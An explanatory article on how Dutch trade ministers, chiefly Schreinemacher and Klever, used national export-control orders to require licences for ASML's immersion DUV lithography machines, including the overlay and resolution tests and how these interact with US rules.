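# Dutch trade ministers and the export controls on ASML chipmaking equipment

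## What power does the Dutch trade minister have over ASML's exports?

The Dutch minister for foreign trade decides whether ASML, a company based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, may export certain models of its lithography machines outside the European Union. These machines use light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, and chipmakers need them to make advanced chips, including the processors that train and run AI systems. ASML has had no licence since 2019 to export its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, to China. Between 2023 and 2025, two ministers, Liesje Schreinemacher and Reinette Klever, extended the controls to older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which Chinese chipmakers had continued to buy. China's government objected. In 2026, members of the US Congress were pressing for even tighter controls.

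An exporter needs a licence from the minister to ship a listed item, and the minister decides case by case. This requirement is less restrictive than a ban and usually covers only listed items, so the minister's power depends a good deal on who writes the lists and the technical terms they use.

### How the machines differ

Chipmakers build chips in layers. For each layer, a lithography machine shines light onto a patterned plate, called a mask, and optics shrink the image onto the wafer. Other machines then deposit material or etch it away. Lithography machines can print finer lines if they use light with a shorter wavelength or optics with a larger numerical aperture, which is a measure of how wide a cone of light reaches the wafer.

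Immersion DUV uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). A lens working in air cannot have a numerical aperture above 1.0, and ASML's "dry" machines reach at most 0.93. Water between the lens and the wafer allows a higher aperture. The XT:1700i, which ASML presented in *ASML Introduces the Industry's Highest NA Immersion Tool for Volume Chip Production* (2005), raised the aperture from 0.93 to 1.2 and improved resolution by 30 percent. Later immersion models reach 1.35.

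EUV machines produce a sharper image by using a shorter wavelength instead. According to ASML's product text, reproduced by Environmental Expert, one such machine, the NXE:3600D, uses 13.5 nm light from a tin plasma and mirrors with an aperture of only 0.33. The small aperture reduces sharpness somewhat, but the fourteen times shorter wavelength more than makes up for it.

Chipmakers still use immersion machines, including alongside EUV machines on the same chip. *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV* (Shilov, 2018) describes an immersion model meant to be used with EUV for the 7 nm and 5 nm generations of chips. A chipmaker without EUV can also split one dense layer into several immersion exposures, a technique called multiple patterning. This takes more steps, but it means a country that cannot buy EUV machines can still make progress.

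Only ASML makes EUV machines. In *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy*, van der Lugt and van der Putten (2022) reported that ASML had 95 percent of the DUV market and the Japanese firm Nikon had the rest. They concluded that American chip rules could not work without ASML. American officials argued that the best machines make the best chips, which could go into highly advanced weapon systems. AI was also part of Washington's reasoning. In March 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended working with the Netherlands and Japan towards a presumption of refusal for both EUV and DUV machines.

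### The EUV stop of 2019

EUV machines already needed an export licence, so the Dutch government could stop their sale to China without a new rule. According to van der Lugt and van der Putten, American officials lobbied the government in 2018 and 2019 to revoke the licences for machines bound for China. In July 2019 White House officials shared a classified intelligence report with the Dutch side, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte agreed to stop the sales after seeing it.

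Chinese demand then shifted to DUV. In the first quarter of 2022, Chinese demand accounted for 34 percent of ASML's sales. The company could not easily give up its DUV business, which had brought in 5.4 billion euros from machine sales in 2020, almost 4 billion of that from the advanced types. The immersion machines that Schreinemacher would later control were not yet on the EU list, so ASML did not have to apply for a licence that a minister could refuse.

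### From a list to a licence

Regulation (EU) 2021/821 governs exports of dual-use goods, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its Annex I, the EU list, sets out the items that need a licence in every member state. Most entries come from international agreements. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025) names five sources, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use technology. Each national government decides on licences for its own exporters.

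The normal way to bring a new kind of chipmaking machine under export control is to propose it at Wassenaar. Once the members adopt an item, the EU copies it into Annex I automatically. Schreinemacher preferred this route because controls work best when many countries apply them, and she promised to submit proposals. But in a letter of 8 March 2023, part of the Dutch government's series *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), she told parliament that the chance of agreement was small, because Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia, a member, could block the proposal.

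Article 9 of the regulation lets a member state ban the export of an unlisted item, or require a licence for it, for reasons of public security or human rights, according to the official summary in EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*. Commercial advantage is not a permitted reason. Article 10 lets member states require licences based on another member state's national list once the Commission has published it. The Commission first did so on 20 October 2023 (European Studies Unit, 2023). Schreinemacher had doubted that many member states would use this power, since few countries have such chipmaking equipment to export.

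In the Netherlands, the trade minister makes this choice. The Dutch government (2008) published the strategic goods decree fifteen years before it was first used for lithography. Article 4 allows the minister to ban exports of dual-use goods missing from the EU list, or require a licence for them, on the same two grounds. The minister does this without an act of parliament, by signing a ministerial order and publishing it in the *Staatscourant*, the official gazette. Schreinemacher signed the order on chipmaking equipment, the Dutch government's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), in June 2023. Klever amended the order, whose annex is the Dutch list, in 2024 and 2025.

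The order prohibits the export of listed equipment without a licence. It covers whole machines and specially designed parts, software and technology. It is "country-neutral", in the Dutch phrase, meaning that it names no destination and the minister weighs the destination in each decision. "Export" means sending something out of the EU's customs territory, so a delivery to a factory in Germany needs no licence under the order.

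ASML submits its export licence applications to Customs, but the minister has the power to grant them. An application must give the destination, including the final one, and the names and addresses of the exporter, the recipient and the end user. Customs can ask for more, such as the sales contract, technical specifications or a statement of end use. Officials assess the product's properties, its possible uses, the end user and the destination country, using public and confidential sources, including reports from the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services.

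The minister may attach conditions or restrictions to a licence, mainly when the government wants extra assurance that a machine will reach the declared customer and be used only for the declared purpose. The minister may also withdraw a licence already granted. The order gives a non-exhaustive list of three grounds for withdrawal: incorrect or incomplete information in the application, a breach of the conditions, and considerations of national foreign and security policy. The last ground does not require wrongdoing by the exporter, so a company that has complied fully can still lose its licence if the government changes its assessment.

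Part of the Dutch control list has since moved to the EU list. The EU list in force since 15 November 2025 includes items on which the international regimes could not agree unanimously but which EU member states endorsed, according to the European Studies Unit's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. The most precise immersion machines are now on the EU list, while a less precise range remains on the Dutch list, under the Dutch government's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025). The Dutch government still decides on licences for both, but a minister can no longer lift the controls on the most precise machines by issuing a national order.

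### The resolution and overlay tests

The Dutch list identifies immersion machines by numerical specifications, not model names. It covers a machine that uses light with a wavelength of 193 nm or longer only if the machine meets both a resolution criterion and an overlay criterion.

The resolution test uses a calculated figure, the "minimum resolvable feature size", which must be 45 nm or less. Klever's order of January 2025, the Dutch government's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), writes the formula out:

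minimum resolvable feature size = (wavelength in nm × 0.25) ÷ maximum numerical aperture

The product page for ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, an immersion machine, lists 193 nm light and an aperture of 1.35. Its calculated resolution is 193 × 0.25 / 1.35 = 35.7 nm, which is under the limit. The page for the *TWINSCAN XT:1460K*, a dry machine, lists the same light and an aperture of up to 0.93. That gives 193 × 0.25 / 0.93 = 51.9 nm, so the machine falls outside the controls. These theoretical figures are somewhat better than the ones ASML quotes for production, which are 38 nm for the immersion machine and 57 nm for the dry one.

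Under the formula, a machine using 193 nm light reaches 45 nm at an aperture of about 1.07, just above the limit of 1.0 for a lens in air. Every dry machine using that light therefore fails the resolution test, while practically every immersion machine passes. Even the XT:1700i of 2005, with an aperture of 1.2, comes out at 40.2 nm. The test therefore does not distinguish a new immersion machine from one nearly two decades old.

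Overlay is "how accurately one chip layer can be printed on top of the previous one", according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2150i* page. The Dutch list uses dedicated chuck overlay, in which the same machine prints both patterns. The chuck is the part that holds the wafer. ASML measures this overlay by printing 49 marks in one exposure field, repeating them in the next layer and comparing the positions, as Raaijmakers describes in the trade publication Bits&Chips. A smaller number means the layers line up better. Overlay matters most in multiple patterning, where several exposures have to interlock to form a single layer, so it is a reasonable proxy for how far a chipmaker can get without EUV.

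Schreinemacher's 2023 order covered machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less. Klever's September 2024 order (Dutch government, *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp*, 2024) added machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm.

ASML does not publish dedicated chuck overlay, the relevant figure, for every model. Its pages for the *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* and *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* give only a "cross-matching" overlay of 2.5 nm, which compares different machines with each other. Anyone who compared that figure with the Dutch list would wrongly conclude that two of the most precise models could be exported without a licence. Raaijmakers reports a dedicated chuck overlay of 1.4 nm for the NXT:2000i and 1 nm for the NXT:2050i. ASML's page for the *TWINSCAN NXT:1965Ci*, an immersion machine with the same 1.35 aperture, gives 2.5 nm or less. With these figures,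 the two tests sort the machines as follows.

| Machine | Aperture | Resolution test | Dedicated chuck overlay | Position under the lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XT:1460K (dry) | 0.93 | 51.9 nm | ≤ 3.5 nm (ASML) | Outside |
| NXT:1965Ci | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | ≤ 2.5 nm (ASML) | Outside, by 0.1 nm |
| NXT:1980Di | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | ≤ 1.6 nm (ASML) | Dutch list since September 2024 |
| NXT:2000i | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | 1.4 nm (Raaijmakers) | Dutch list from September 2023, EU list since November 2025 |
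| NXT:2050i | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | 1.0 nm (Raaijmakers) | Dutch list from September 2023, EU list since November 2025 |

The NXT:1980Di is harder to classify because it has two overlay figures. When ASML shipped the first one, it advertised a demonstrated overlay of 1.2 nm, in a release published by EEJournal as *ASML ships new TWINSCAN NXT immersion lithography platform* (2015). By that figure, the machine would have needed a licence from the start of the Dutch controls. But the Dutch list refers to the *maximum* overlay value, which most naturally means the figure the maker guarantees rather than the best it has achieved. The guaranteed figure is 1.6 nm, which kept the machine off the Dutch list for another year.

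### What the minister weighs

The tests settle only whether ASML must apply. For the decision itself the cabinet adopted a special framework for semiconductor technology on 18 December 2020 and informed parliament in confidence the same day. Schreinemacher described it publicly on 1 December 2022, in a letter in the series Dutch government's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022). The ordinary assessment of dual-use goods, she wrote, did not do justice to a technology that goes into refrigerators and weapons alike. With national security as the starting point, the framework has three aims:

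1. to keep Dutch goods from contributing to unwanted end use, such as military deployment or weapons of mass destruction;
2. to avoid unwanted strategic dependence;
3. to keep Dutch technological leadership and Western standards.

When Schreinemacher repeated the list in March 2023 she left out the Western standards.

Preventing military use fits easily within the public security ground of Article 9. Technological leadership is harder to place there because it sounds like industrial policy. In the explanatory note to the 2023 order, Schreinemacher left some room for it by citing, besides weapons, other significant consequences for the long-term public security interests of the Netherlands and its allies, which she did not list. She also told parliament that, under the framework, the government weighs the aims separately in each case and that the way it does so can change over time. A minister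 can therefore become stricter or more lenient without changing the published rules.

### Who has held the office

Six people have held the trade portfolio since January 2022. Two of them were state secretaries, who rank below ministers but have the same power to sign export control orders.

- **Liesje Schreinemacher**, minister: 10 January 2022 to 4 December 2023
- **Geoffrey van Leeuwen**, acting minister during Schreinemacher's maternity leave: 4 December 2023 to 15 April 2024
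- **Liesje Schreinemacher**, again: 15 April to 2 July 2024
- **Reinette Klever**, minister: 2 July 2024 to 3 June 2025
- **Hanneke Boerma**, state secretary: 19 June to 22 August 2025
- **Aukje de Vries**, state secretary: Boerma's successor, until 23 February 2026
- **Sjoerd Sjoerdsma**, minister: since 23 February 2026

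## What did Schreinemacher decide, and how did she explain it?

Schreinemacher had been minister for almost nine months when the United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China on 7 October 2022. American officials expected the Netherlands and Japan to follow. Over the next eleven months she refused to copy the American rules, negotiated confidentially with Washington, and then required ASML to get a Dutch licence to export its best immersion machines. She said throughout that the Netherlands was making its own decision about its security.

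### The American rules of October 2022

The new rules restricted sales to China of advanced chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), a press release from the US export control agency. An exporter also needed a licence to send anything covered by American export law to a factory in China that made chips past any of these thresholds:

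- logic chips with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, at 16 or 14 nm or below;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less;
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

Officials would start from a "presumption of denial" if a Chinese company owned the factory, and would judge applications for multinationals' factories in China case by case.

The rules covered people as well as goods. From 12 October, "US persons" needed a licence to support the development or production of such chips in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) argued that it was hard to tell which items would end up in weapons because China was merging its civilian and military industry. The licence requirement therefore applied even when the person could not determine the exact end use.

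Schreinemacher told parliament on 1 December 2022 that the measures affected Dutch companies indirectly, through their American subsidiaries and staff. She said in the Dutch government's letter that her priority was to clarify what the rules meant for those companies. She was also talking to Washington about unforeseen effects on competition. A week earlier she had told parliament that for a long time even the Americans had not been sure whom the rules covered. ASML estimated the possible effect at roughly 5 percent of group sales.

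### "One-to-one"

Bloomberg reported in July 2022 that American officials wanted ASML to stop selling older DUV machines to China. Laurens Dassen, an MP for the pro-European party Volt, asked Schreinemacher whether the US deputy commerce secretary, Don Graves, had made that request to her on 1 June. In her written answers, published by the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, as *Vragen van het lid Dassen* (2022), she declined to say, citing confidentiality. But she answered yes when Dassen asked whether she allowed for economic motives behind the proposed ban.

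Ten days later, on 18 November, the newspaper NRC published an interview in which she said, "The Netherlands will not copy the American measures one-to-one." It was the first time Dutch officials had set out their position in public, according to *Dutch minister says can’t blindly follow US diktat*, a Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post.

The press took this as defiance, though she had ruled out little beyond copying the American rules. *Dutch will restrict China chip exports ‘on their own terms’* (2022), in the export-control trade publication WorldECR, opened by reporting that the Netherlands would not succumb to American pressure, but the quotations further down are milder. Schreinemacher said that the two governments had been talking intensively for two years, that they could reach a deal within a few months, and that the Netherlands wanted tighter restrictions, on its own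 terms. She also said that the Americans needed the Netherlands and that she would not easily give away the bargaining room that Dutch companies provided.

On 22 November, MPs questioned her about the interview. According to the Tweede Kamer's official record, *Vragenuur*, Marieke Koekkoek of Volt asked whether it was wise for the Netherlands to take a first step towards the United States. Schreinemacher replied that she saw any restriction as a new Dutch judgement about national security, based on the three aims of the cabinet's semiconductor framework. Koekkoek then suggested negotiating as one European front. Schreinemacher was wary, saying the Netherlands would be worse off if it put DUV technology in a European basket and Europe then gave it away to the Americans in the talks. She wanted to defend Dutch economic interests alongside security.

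She also told Koekkoek that EUV machines were on the Wassenaar list because many countries had agreed to put them there, not because of a bilateral deal with Washington. This fairly explains why ASML needs a licence to export them, but it leaves out why the Dutch government stopped granting one for China in 2019, after American lobbying.

One MP, Alexander Hammelburg of the liberal party D66, complained that he had to read about the dilemma in NRC instead of in a letter to parliament. The letter of 1 December followed, with a confidential annex, and MPs also received confidential briefings. On 12 December the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* reported that the Netherlands had agreed to limit exports of chip technology to China. Hammelburg and his party colleague Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, who would become trade minister himself in 2026, asked whether this was true. Schreinemacher answered on 20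 December, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Hammelburg en Sjoerdsma* (2022). She would not discuss talks with partner countries, and said that no policy changes were at hand "at this moment".

In mid-January 2023, two days before Prime Minister Rutte met President Biden, Schreinemacher appeared on the television programme *Buitenhof*. She again said that the Netherlands would not summarily accept the American rules and was consulting European and Asian allies, as Reuters reported in the South China Morning Post's *Netherlands won’t summarily agree to US export restrictions on China*. This time she gave more weight to the American case, saying that Washington had "justified worries" about dependence on Asia, where 80 percent of advanced chips are made, and about chips ending up in military equipment or being used against the Netherlands.

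### The understanding of January 2023

Dutch and Japanese officials finished talks in Washington on Friday 27 January with an American side led by Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the talks had produced an agreement. The Netherlands and Japan would extend some of the October controls to their own companies, including ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron, according to the Bloomberg story carried by The Japan Times (2023). There was no plan to announce the restrictions publicly, and putting them into law could take months.

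The governments kept to that plan. In *Biden’s huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch*, Durbin and Madhani (2023) cited a source who confirmed the deal, but White House spokesman John Kirby declined to say whether one existed. Rutte said the material was so sensitive that his government chose to communicate about it "in a very limited way". In *How US-Japan-Netherlands agreement on chip export restrictions may play out in China*, Che also found that none of the three governments had disclosed details.

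ASML said it did not know the details either. In a statement on 28 January, ASML (2023) said that officials still had to work out the measures and turn them into legislation, and that it expected no material effect on its outlook for 2023.

Because the terms are secret, outsiders cannot check whether Schreinemacher's later order carried out all of the understanding, carried out part of it, or went beyond it. The timing casts some doubt on her "not at hand" answer to MPs on 20 December, because the reported agreement came less than six weeks later. The answer may have been literally true, since the cabinet had not yet announced or perhaps even settled anything, but it gave MPs little idea of how close a change was.

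### The letter of March 2023

Schreinemacher announced the change on 8 March. In the Dutch government's letter to parliament, she wrote that it would place export controls on "very specific" technologies in which the Netherlands held a unique and leading position, such as the most advanced immersion DUV lithography and deposition. She said these technologies, combined with equipment made elsewhere, were crucial for making advanced chips.

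She gave two reasons for acting. The first was that chipmaking technology had advanced, which changed the security effects of exporting it, including for equipment that did not yet need a licence. The second was that talks with international partners had shown that some additional national controls were necessary. She did not identify the partners, and her letter does not mention the United States or China. The only non-EU country it names is Russia, as the likely obstacle to a decision at Wassenaar.

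She cited that obstacle as her reason for a national list, since she wanted the technology under control as soon as possible. She called the selection of equipment "surgical". A narrow list would avoid needless disruption to supply chains. She also wanted to take into account that Dutch companies should not face much heavier restrictions than their foreign competitors.

Schreinemacher's officials had already been in intensive contact with the European Commission and the other member states to explain the measure and win support, and would continue for months to embed the list in Europe as well as they could. As in November, she was seeking European backing for a decision that would remain with the Dutch government.

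The letter did not define "most advanced". In its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), published the same day, ASML took the phrase to mean the NXT:2000i and later immersion systems. The company expected no material effect on its 2023 outlook or its longer-term scenarios. It argued that customers making mainly older kinds of chips could manage with less advanced immersion machines, and that its long-term forecasts were based more on worldwide demand than on where the machines went.

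Derk Jan Eppink, an MP for the right-wing party JA21, asked why Schreinemacher had not named China. She answered in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Eppink* (2023), dated 11 April, that Dutch export control policy is country-neutral. Eppink thought a clear line would work better than case-by-case judgement, which might let technology get past the controls or lead governments to bargain over each licence. Schreinemacher disagreed with both objections, saying that the risk of unwanted end use differed between transactions with the same country and that the Netherlands would assess every application nationally and on its merits.

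Schreinemacher's answer on smuggling was that a buyer cannot simply move one of these machines to another site, because of its size and complexity and the technical demands on the building. Staff from the Netherlands also have to set it up and get it working, and they need export licences to do so. She planned no end date for the controls, though a minister could withdraw them if the need disappeared. If exports of more ordinary equipment turned out to harm security, the cabinet would consider widening the list.

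### The order of June 2023

The government published the order on 30 June 2023, and it took effect on 1 September. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), Schreinemacher said, "We've taken this step on national security grounds." The government aimed to address the most important vulnerabilities without unnecessarily disrupting chip production worldwide.

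The annex to the Dutch government's order was wider than lithography, though each entry was narrow. It required a licence for:

- **Immersion lithography machines** that pass the resolution test and have a dedicated chuck overlay of 1.50 nm or less. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) later confirmed that this meant the NXT:2000i and its successors, as the company had guessed in March.
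- **EUV pellicles**, thin membranes that keep dust off the mask in an EUV machine, and equipment for making them.
- **Atomic layer deposition tools** for titanium aluminium carbide. This is a "work function" metal, which sets the voltage at which a transistor switches on.
- **Epitaxy tools**, which grow crystalline layers of silicon or silicon-germanium, if they work at 685 °C or below and have several chambers, including one for cleaning the wafer, with a high vacuum or inert atmosphere between steps.
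- **Plasma deposition tools** that can fill gaps less than 25 nm wide between metal lines with insulating material, without leaving voids.
- **Software** specially designed for any of this equipment, and the **technology** needed to develop, make or use it.

The ministry expected 24 applications at first and then 20 a year, from a very small number of companies. It estimated that the one-off paperwork would cost these companies between 188,000 and 334,000 euros in total. The number of applications is a poor guide to the number of machines, since one licence can cover several shipments.

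ASML's forecast that the controls would have no material effect proved correct in 2023, partly because Chinese customers bought early. Its sales to China soared that year, from 8 percent of its total sales in the first quarter to 24 percent in the second and nearly half in the third, Bloomberg reported in Data Center Knowledge's *US Pressured Netherlands to Block China-Bound Chip Machinery* (2024). Chinese imports of lithography machines from July to November rose more than fivefold, to 3.7 billion dollars. These figures include machines that the order did not cover, but Bloomberg attributed the surge to companies stocking up before the controls. Schreinemacher had wanted to give exporters time to adapt, and the almost six months between her letter and the start of the licence requirement also gave their Chinese customers time to buy.

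### Did she copy the American rules?

The American rules of October 2022 and the Dutch order of June 2023 differ enough to test her promise. This table compares them.

| | American rules | Dutch order |
|---|---|---|
| **Items** | Advanced chips, computers containing them, certain chipmaking equipment, and any item under US export law bound for an advanced chip factory in China | Specified chipmaking equipment and EUV pellicles, with related parts, software and technology |
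| **Destinations** | Name China as the target of the new controls | Names no country; applies to exports from the Netherlands to any destination outside the EU |
| **People** | US persons need a licence to support advanced chip production in China | No separate rule for Dutch citizens or residents |
| **Licensing policy** | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned factories; case by case for many foreign-owned ones | Case by case for every application |

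The Netherlands did not copy the American measures exactly on any of the four points. The two countries' rules on people differ a little less than they appear to, because Schreinemacher had told Eppink that Dutch staff would need export licences to install a machine. But an engineer who used no controlled Dutch technology would not need the minister's permission to work for a Chinese chipmaker, whereas an American engineer might need permission from the US government.

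The difference in licensing policy matters most and is the hardest to verify. A Dutch minister can refuse every Chinese application under a country-neutral order, which would have the same result for the Chinese buyer as a presumption of denial. The Dutch government did not do this at first. By early February 2024 it had granted a few licences for China under the new order, although it had partly revoked one within four months of the order taking effect.

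### The licence withdrawal of winter 2023–24

On 1 January 2024 ASML announced that the Dutch government had "recently" revoked part of a licence for shipping NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines in 2023. In its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), the company said this affected a small number of customers in China and that it expected no material effect on its 2023 results. The machines cost 80 to 90 million euros each, according to DutchNews' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024).

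The order contains no formal ban on sending these machines to China and does not mention 1 January, although some reports at the time described that date as the start of such a ban. More likely, the licence was about to expire, since ASML described it as covering shipments in 2023. If Bloomberg's timing is right, the government cut the licence short by weeks at most.

Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that Sullivan had called the Dutch government about the shipments late in 2023. Dutch officials asked the Americans to contact ASML directly. US officials then asked the company to halt scheduled deliveries immediately, and ASML cancelled a limited number. The request came after the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had used ASML's immersion machines to make the advanced processor in a new Huawei smartphone.

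Bloomberg's sources said ASML cancelled orders at Washington's request, while ASML described a decision by the Dutch government. Both accounts could be true if the revocation followed the American calls, but nobody has published its date. Schreinemacher had begun her maternity leave on 4 December, so the reported timing suggests that the acting minister, Geoffrey van Leeuwen, took the decision, but does not prove it.

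Van Leeuwen answered questions about the withdrawal on 5 February 2024, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zeedijk* (2024). He would not comment on individual licences, but said that in general the government's risk assessment could lead it to allow an export, refuse it or revise an earlier judgement. An MP for the centrist party New Social Contract had asked whether the Americans had requested the withdrawal and whether they had promised anything in return. Van Leeuwen said only that the government was in regular contact with partners in Europe, the US and Asia, and did not disclose what they discussed.

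In another answer, Van Leeuwen explained that no licences for this equipment had existed before 1 September 2023 because exporters had not needed any. The government had therefore approved the shipments and changed its mind within four months. The order allows such a reversal on grounds of foreign and security policy. MPs had asked Van Leeuwen what had changed, but he did not explain.

Van Leeuwen discussed the general policy further in a committee debate on 29 February. According to the Dutch government's record, Gijs Tuinman of the farmers' party BBB asked whether cutting off ASML's machines would make China develop its own faster. ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, had been giving the same warning. Van Leeuwen conceded that he could not rule it out, but said national security did not always allow that kind of calculation. He called the Dutch chip equipment companies the "star players"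 of the economy and said the government sometimes weighed a measure for half a year before restricting them. Like Schreinemacher, he insisted that the controls were surgical and not directed against China.

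## What did Klever add, and why did it suit ASML and Washington?

Reinette Klever became trade minister on 2 July 2024, in the cabinet of Prime Minister Dick Schoof. The Dutch export control list she inherited left out two immersion models, the NXT:1970i and the NXT:1980i line, which includes the NXT:1980Di, so ASML could export them without a Dutch licence. But since November 2023 it had needed an American licence to ship them to some Chinese factories, even from the Netherlands.

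### How American law reached a Dutch machine

American export law covers some foreign-made machines because they contain American parts. For most destinations, including China, this normally applies only if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of the machine's value, the "de minimis" threshold in section 734.4 of the regulations published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

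BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) lowered the threshold to zero for one class of lithography equipment from 17 November 2023. From then on, controlled American content "in any quantity" could be enough to bring the equipment under US rules. BIS cited advanced weapons and AI systems that speed up military decisions as reasons for the controls.

The zero threshold in regulation 734.4(a)(3) applies only if the buyer will use the machine to develop or produce certain advanced chips. It does not apply if the country from which the machine was first exported "has a commodity specified on an export control list". The sensible reading is that the country must list the machine in question, although under the literal wording it could list any commodity. The sensible reading is supported by a footnote about Japan, which had put immersion lithography equipment on its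 own list in July 2023.

The clause applies regardless of how strictly the other country licenses the machine. A Dutch licence requirement was therefore enough to exempt a machine from the American rule, even if the Dutch minister then approved a sale that Washington would have refused. Schreinemacher's 2023 order had already met this condition for the NXT:2000i and later models. It covered only machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, so the two older models remained under the American rule.

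### The order of September 2024

Klever closed the gap two months after taking office. On 2 September she signed an order extending the export controls to immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm, along with the software and technology for them. She published the order on 6 September, and it took effect the next day.

The ministry expected nine licence applications at first and five a year after that, compared with the 24 and 20 it had forecast for the 2023 order. It estimated that the one-off paperwork would cost all the companies together 15,000 to 24,000 euros. Licences already granted for the more precise machines stayed valid.

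Klever said in Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that she had made the decision "for reasons of security" and that technological advances had increased the risks of exporting this equipment, especially in the current geopolitical context. The equipment was not new, since ASML had shipped the first NXT:1980Di in 2015, so her argument makes more sense if the advance was in what chipmakers could do with the machines. That reading fits the explanatory note in the Dutch government's order, which says these machines, too, could help make advanced chips that contribute crucially to certain military applications.

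ASML described the change mostly as administrative. In its statement of 6 September, it cited regulation 734.4(a)(3) and said it would now apply for licenses for the two models to the Dutch government "rather than the US government". ASML called the order a technical change, believed it would "harmonize the approach for issuing export licenses", and expected no effect on its financial outlook.

### A tighter control or a new regulator?

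Techzine's *Dutch government ‘harmonizes’ ASML restrictions with US* summed up the order as "same rules, a different regulator", and the start date supports this. According to the explanatory note, the order took effect the day after publication to spare the industry significant disadvantages as far as possible. Exporters usually want time to prepare for a new restriction, so this reason makes more sense if the order also freed ASML from having to ask Washington for permission.

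But the Dutch and American rules differed slightly. The American regulation applied only to machines meant for advanced chips, although Techzine wrote that the United States had already blocked the two models for Chinese customers. The Dutch requirement applies to every export outside the EU, whatever chips the buyer makes. Under the American regulation, a Chinese factory making older kinds of chips could have bought an NXT:1980i without an American licence, but since 7 September 2024 ASML has needed a Dutch licence for that sale.

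The order moved the decision on sales to advanced factories to The Hague and created a new Dutch control over other sales. The government does not publish how many licences the minister refuses, so it is unclear how much the order tightened the controls. ASML did not change its forecast, which suggests that it expected to keep most of the business.

Washington had reasons to welcome the order even though it displaced an American claim. The claim depended on American parts, and companies had warned BIS that controls of this kind encourage foreign manufacturers to "design out" American products. ASML could, at least in theory, have escaped the zero threshold by replacing those parts, but replacing them would not free it from a Dutch licence requirement. BIS had also told critics of its unilateral approach that it was acting because it expected other countries to adopt the controls formally.

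ASML benefited because it could apply to one government for export licences across its whole immersion range, and that government consulted it. But Techzine reported that the company's new chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had called the American-led curbs "economically motivated".

Dirk Beljaarts, the economy minister and a fellow member of the right-wing populist PVV, had similar doubts. He suspected that "other interests" besides security were involved, according to NL Times' *Disagreements among PVV ministers over ASML export restrictions* (2024), and suggested that the Americans might be acting partly out of economic self-interest. He said of the decision, "It may not be my way." Klever denied that economic motives had played a role or that the Americans had prompted her, saying, "We decide that ourselves." After a cabinet meeting, she said that she and Beljaarts supported the same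 line, and he acknowledged that the measures were based on security.

### Servicing and American pressure

An immersion machine needs spare parts, software and maintenance for years after delivery, so a government can restrict a Chinese factory's output by withholding them, without blocking sales of new machines. In April 2024, before Klever took office, the Biden administration was urging the Netherlands to make companies stop servicing sensitive machines that Chinese customers already owned, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024).

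Laurens Dassen of Volt asked Klever in September whether the government planned to stop renewing licences for spare parts. She confirmed on 4 October, in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel* (2024), that her order also covered servicing of the older machines. The Dutch rules control servicing through the specially designed parts, software and technology it requires. She added that requiring licences did not mean the government would stop granting them, but she did not say whether it would renew the existing ones.

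Dassen also challenged the security argument. He said Chinese companies could make advanced chips on ASML's older machines only with very advanced American etching equipment. He added that American companies had remained free to sell this equipment to China after Washington pressed the Dutch to stop EUV exports, and that the United States restricted those sales in October 2022 only after Dutch companies had insisted on equal treatment. Klever did not confirm or dispute this. She said the Netherlands shared its partners' concerns, wanted a level playing field and made its own assessment.

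Most of Klever's published explanations are short written answers like these, and she disclosed less in them than Schreinemacher did in her exchanges with MPs. In the reply to Dassen, Klever said four times, in identical words, that she would not discuss the content of talks with foreign partners.

Dassen asked how refusing licences would affect the competitive position of the Netherlands and the EU in chip technology. Klever said that security was decisive, though the government also considered business interests such as a level playing field. She had not examined the precise implications of granting or refusing individual licences, and they played no role in those decisions. This seems inconsistent with the cabinet's 2020 framework, which includes Dutch technological leadership among the aims to weigh in each case.

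Two MPs from the conservative-liberal VVD asked whether the government wanted to restrict ASML's exports to China. "No," Klever answered in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kamminga en Martens-America (beiden VVD)* (2024), explaining that the measure controlled exports but did not restrict them. Her answer matches the text of the order, but a licence requirement has little purpose unless the minister is prepared to refuse some applications. She declined to give figures when the MPs asked how many licences for spare parts in China were in force and how many would expire that year.

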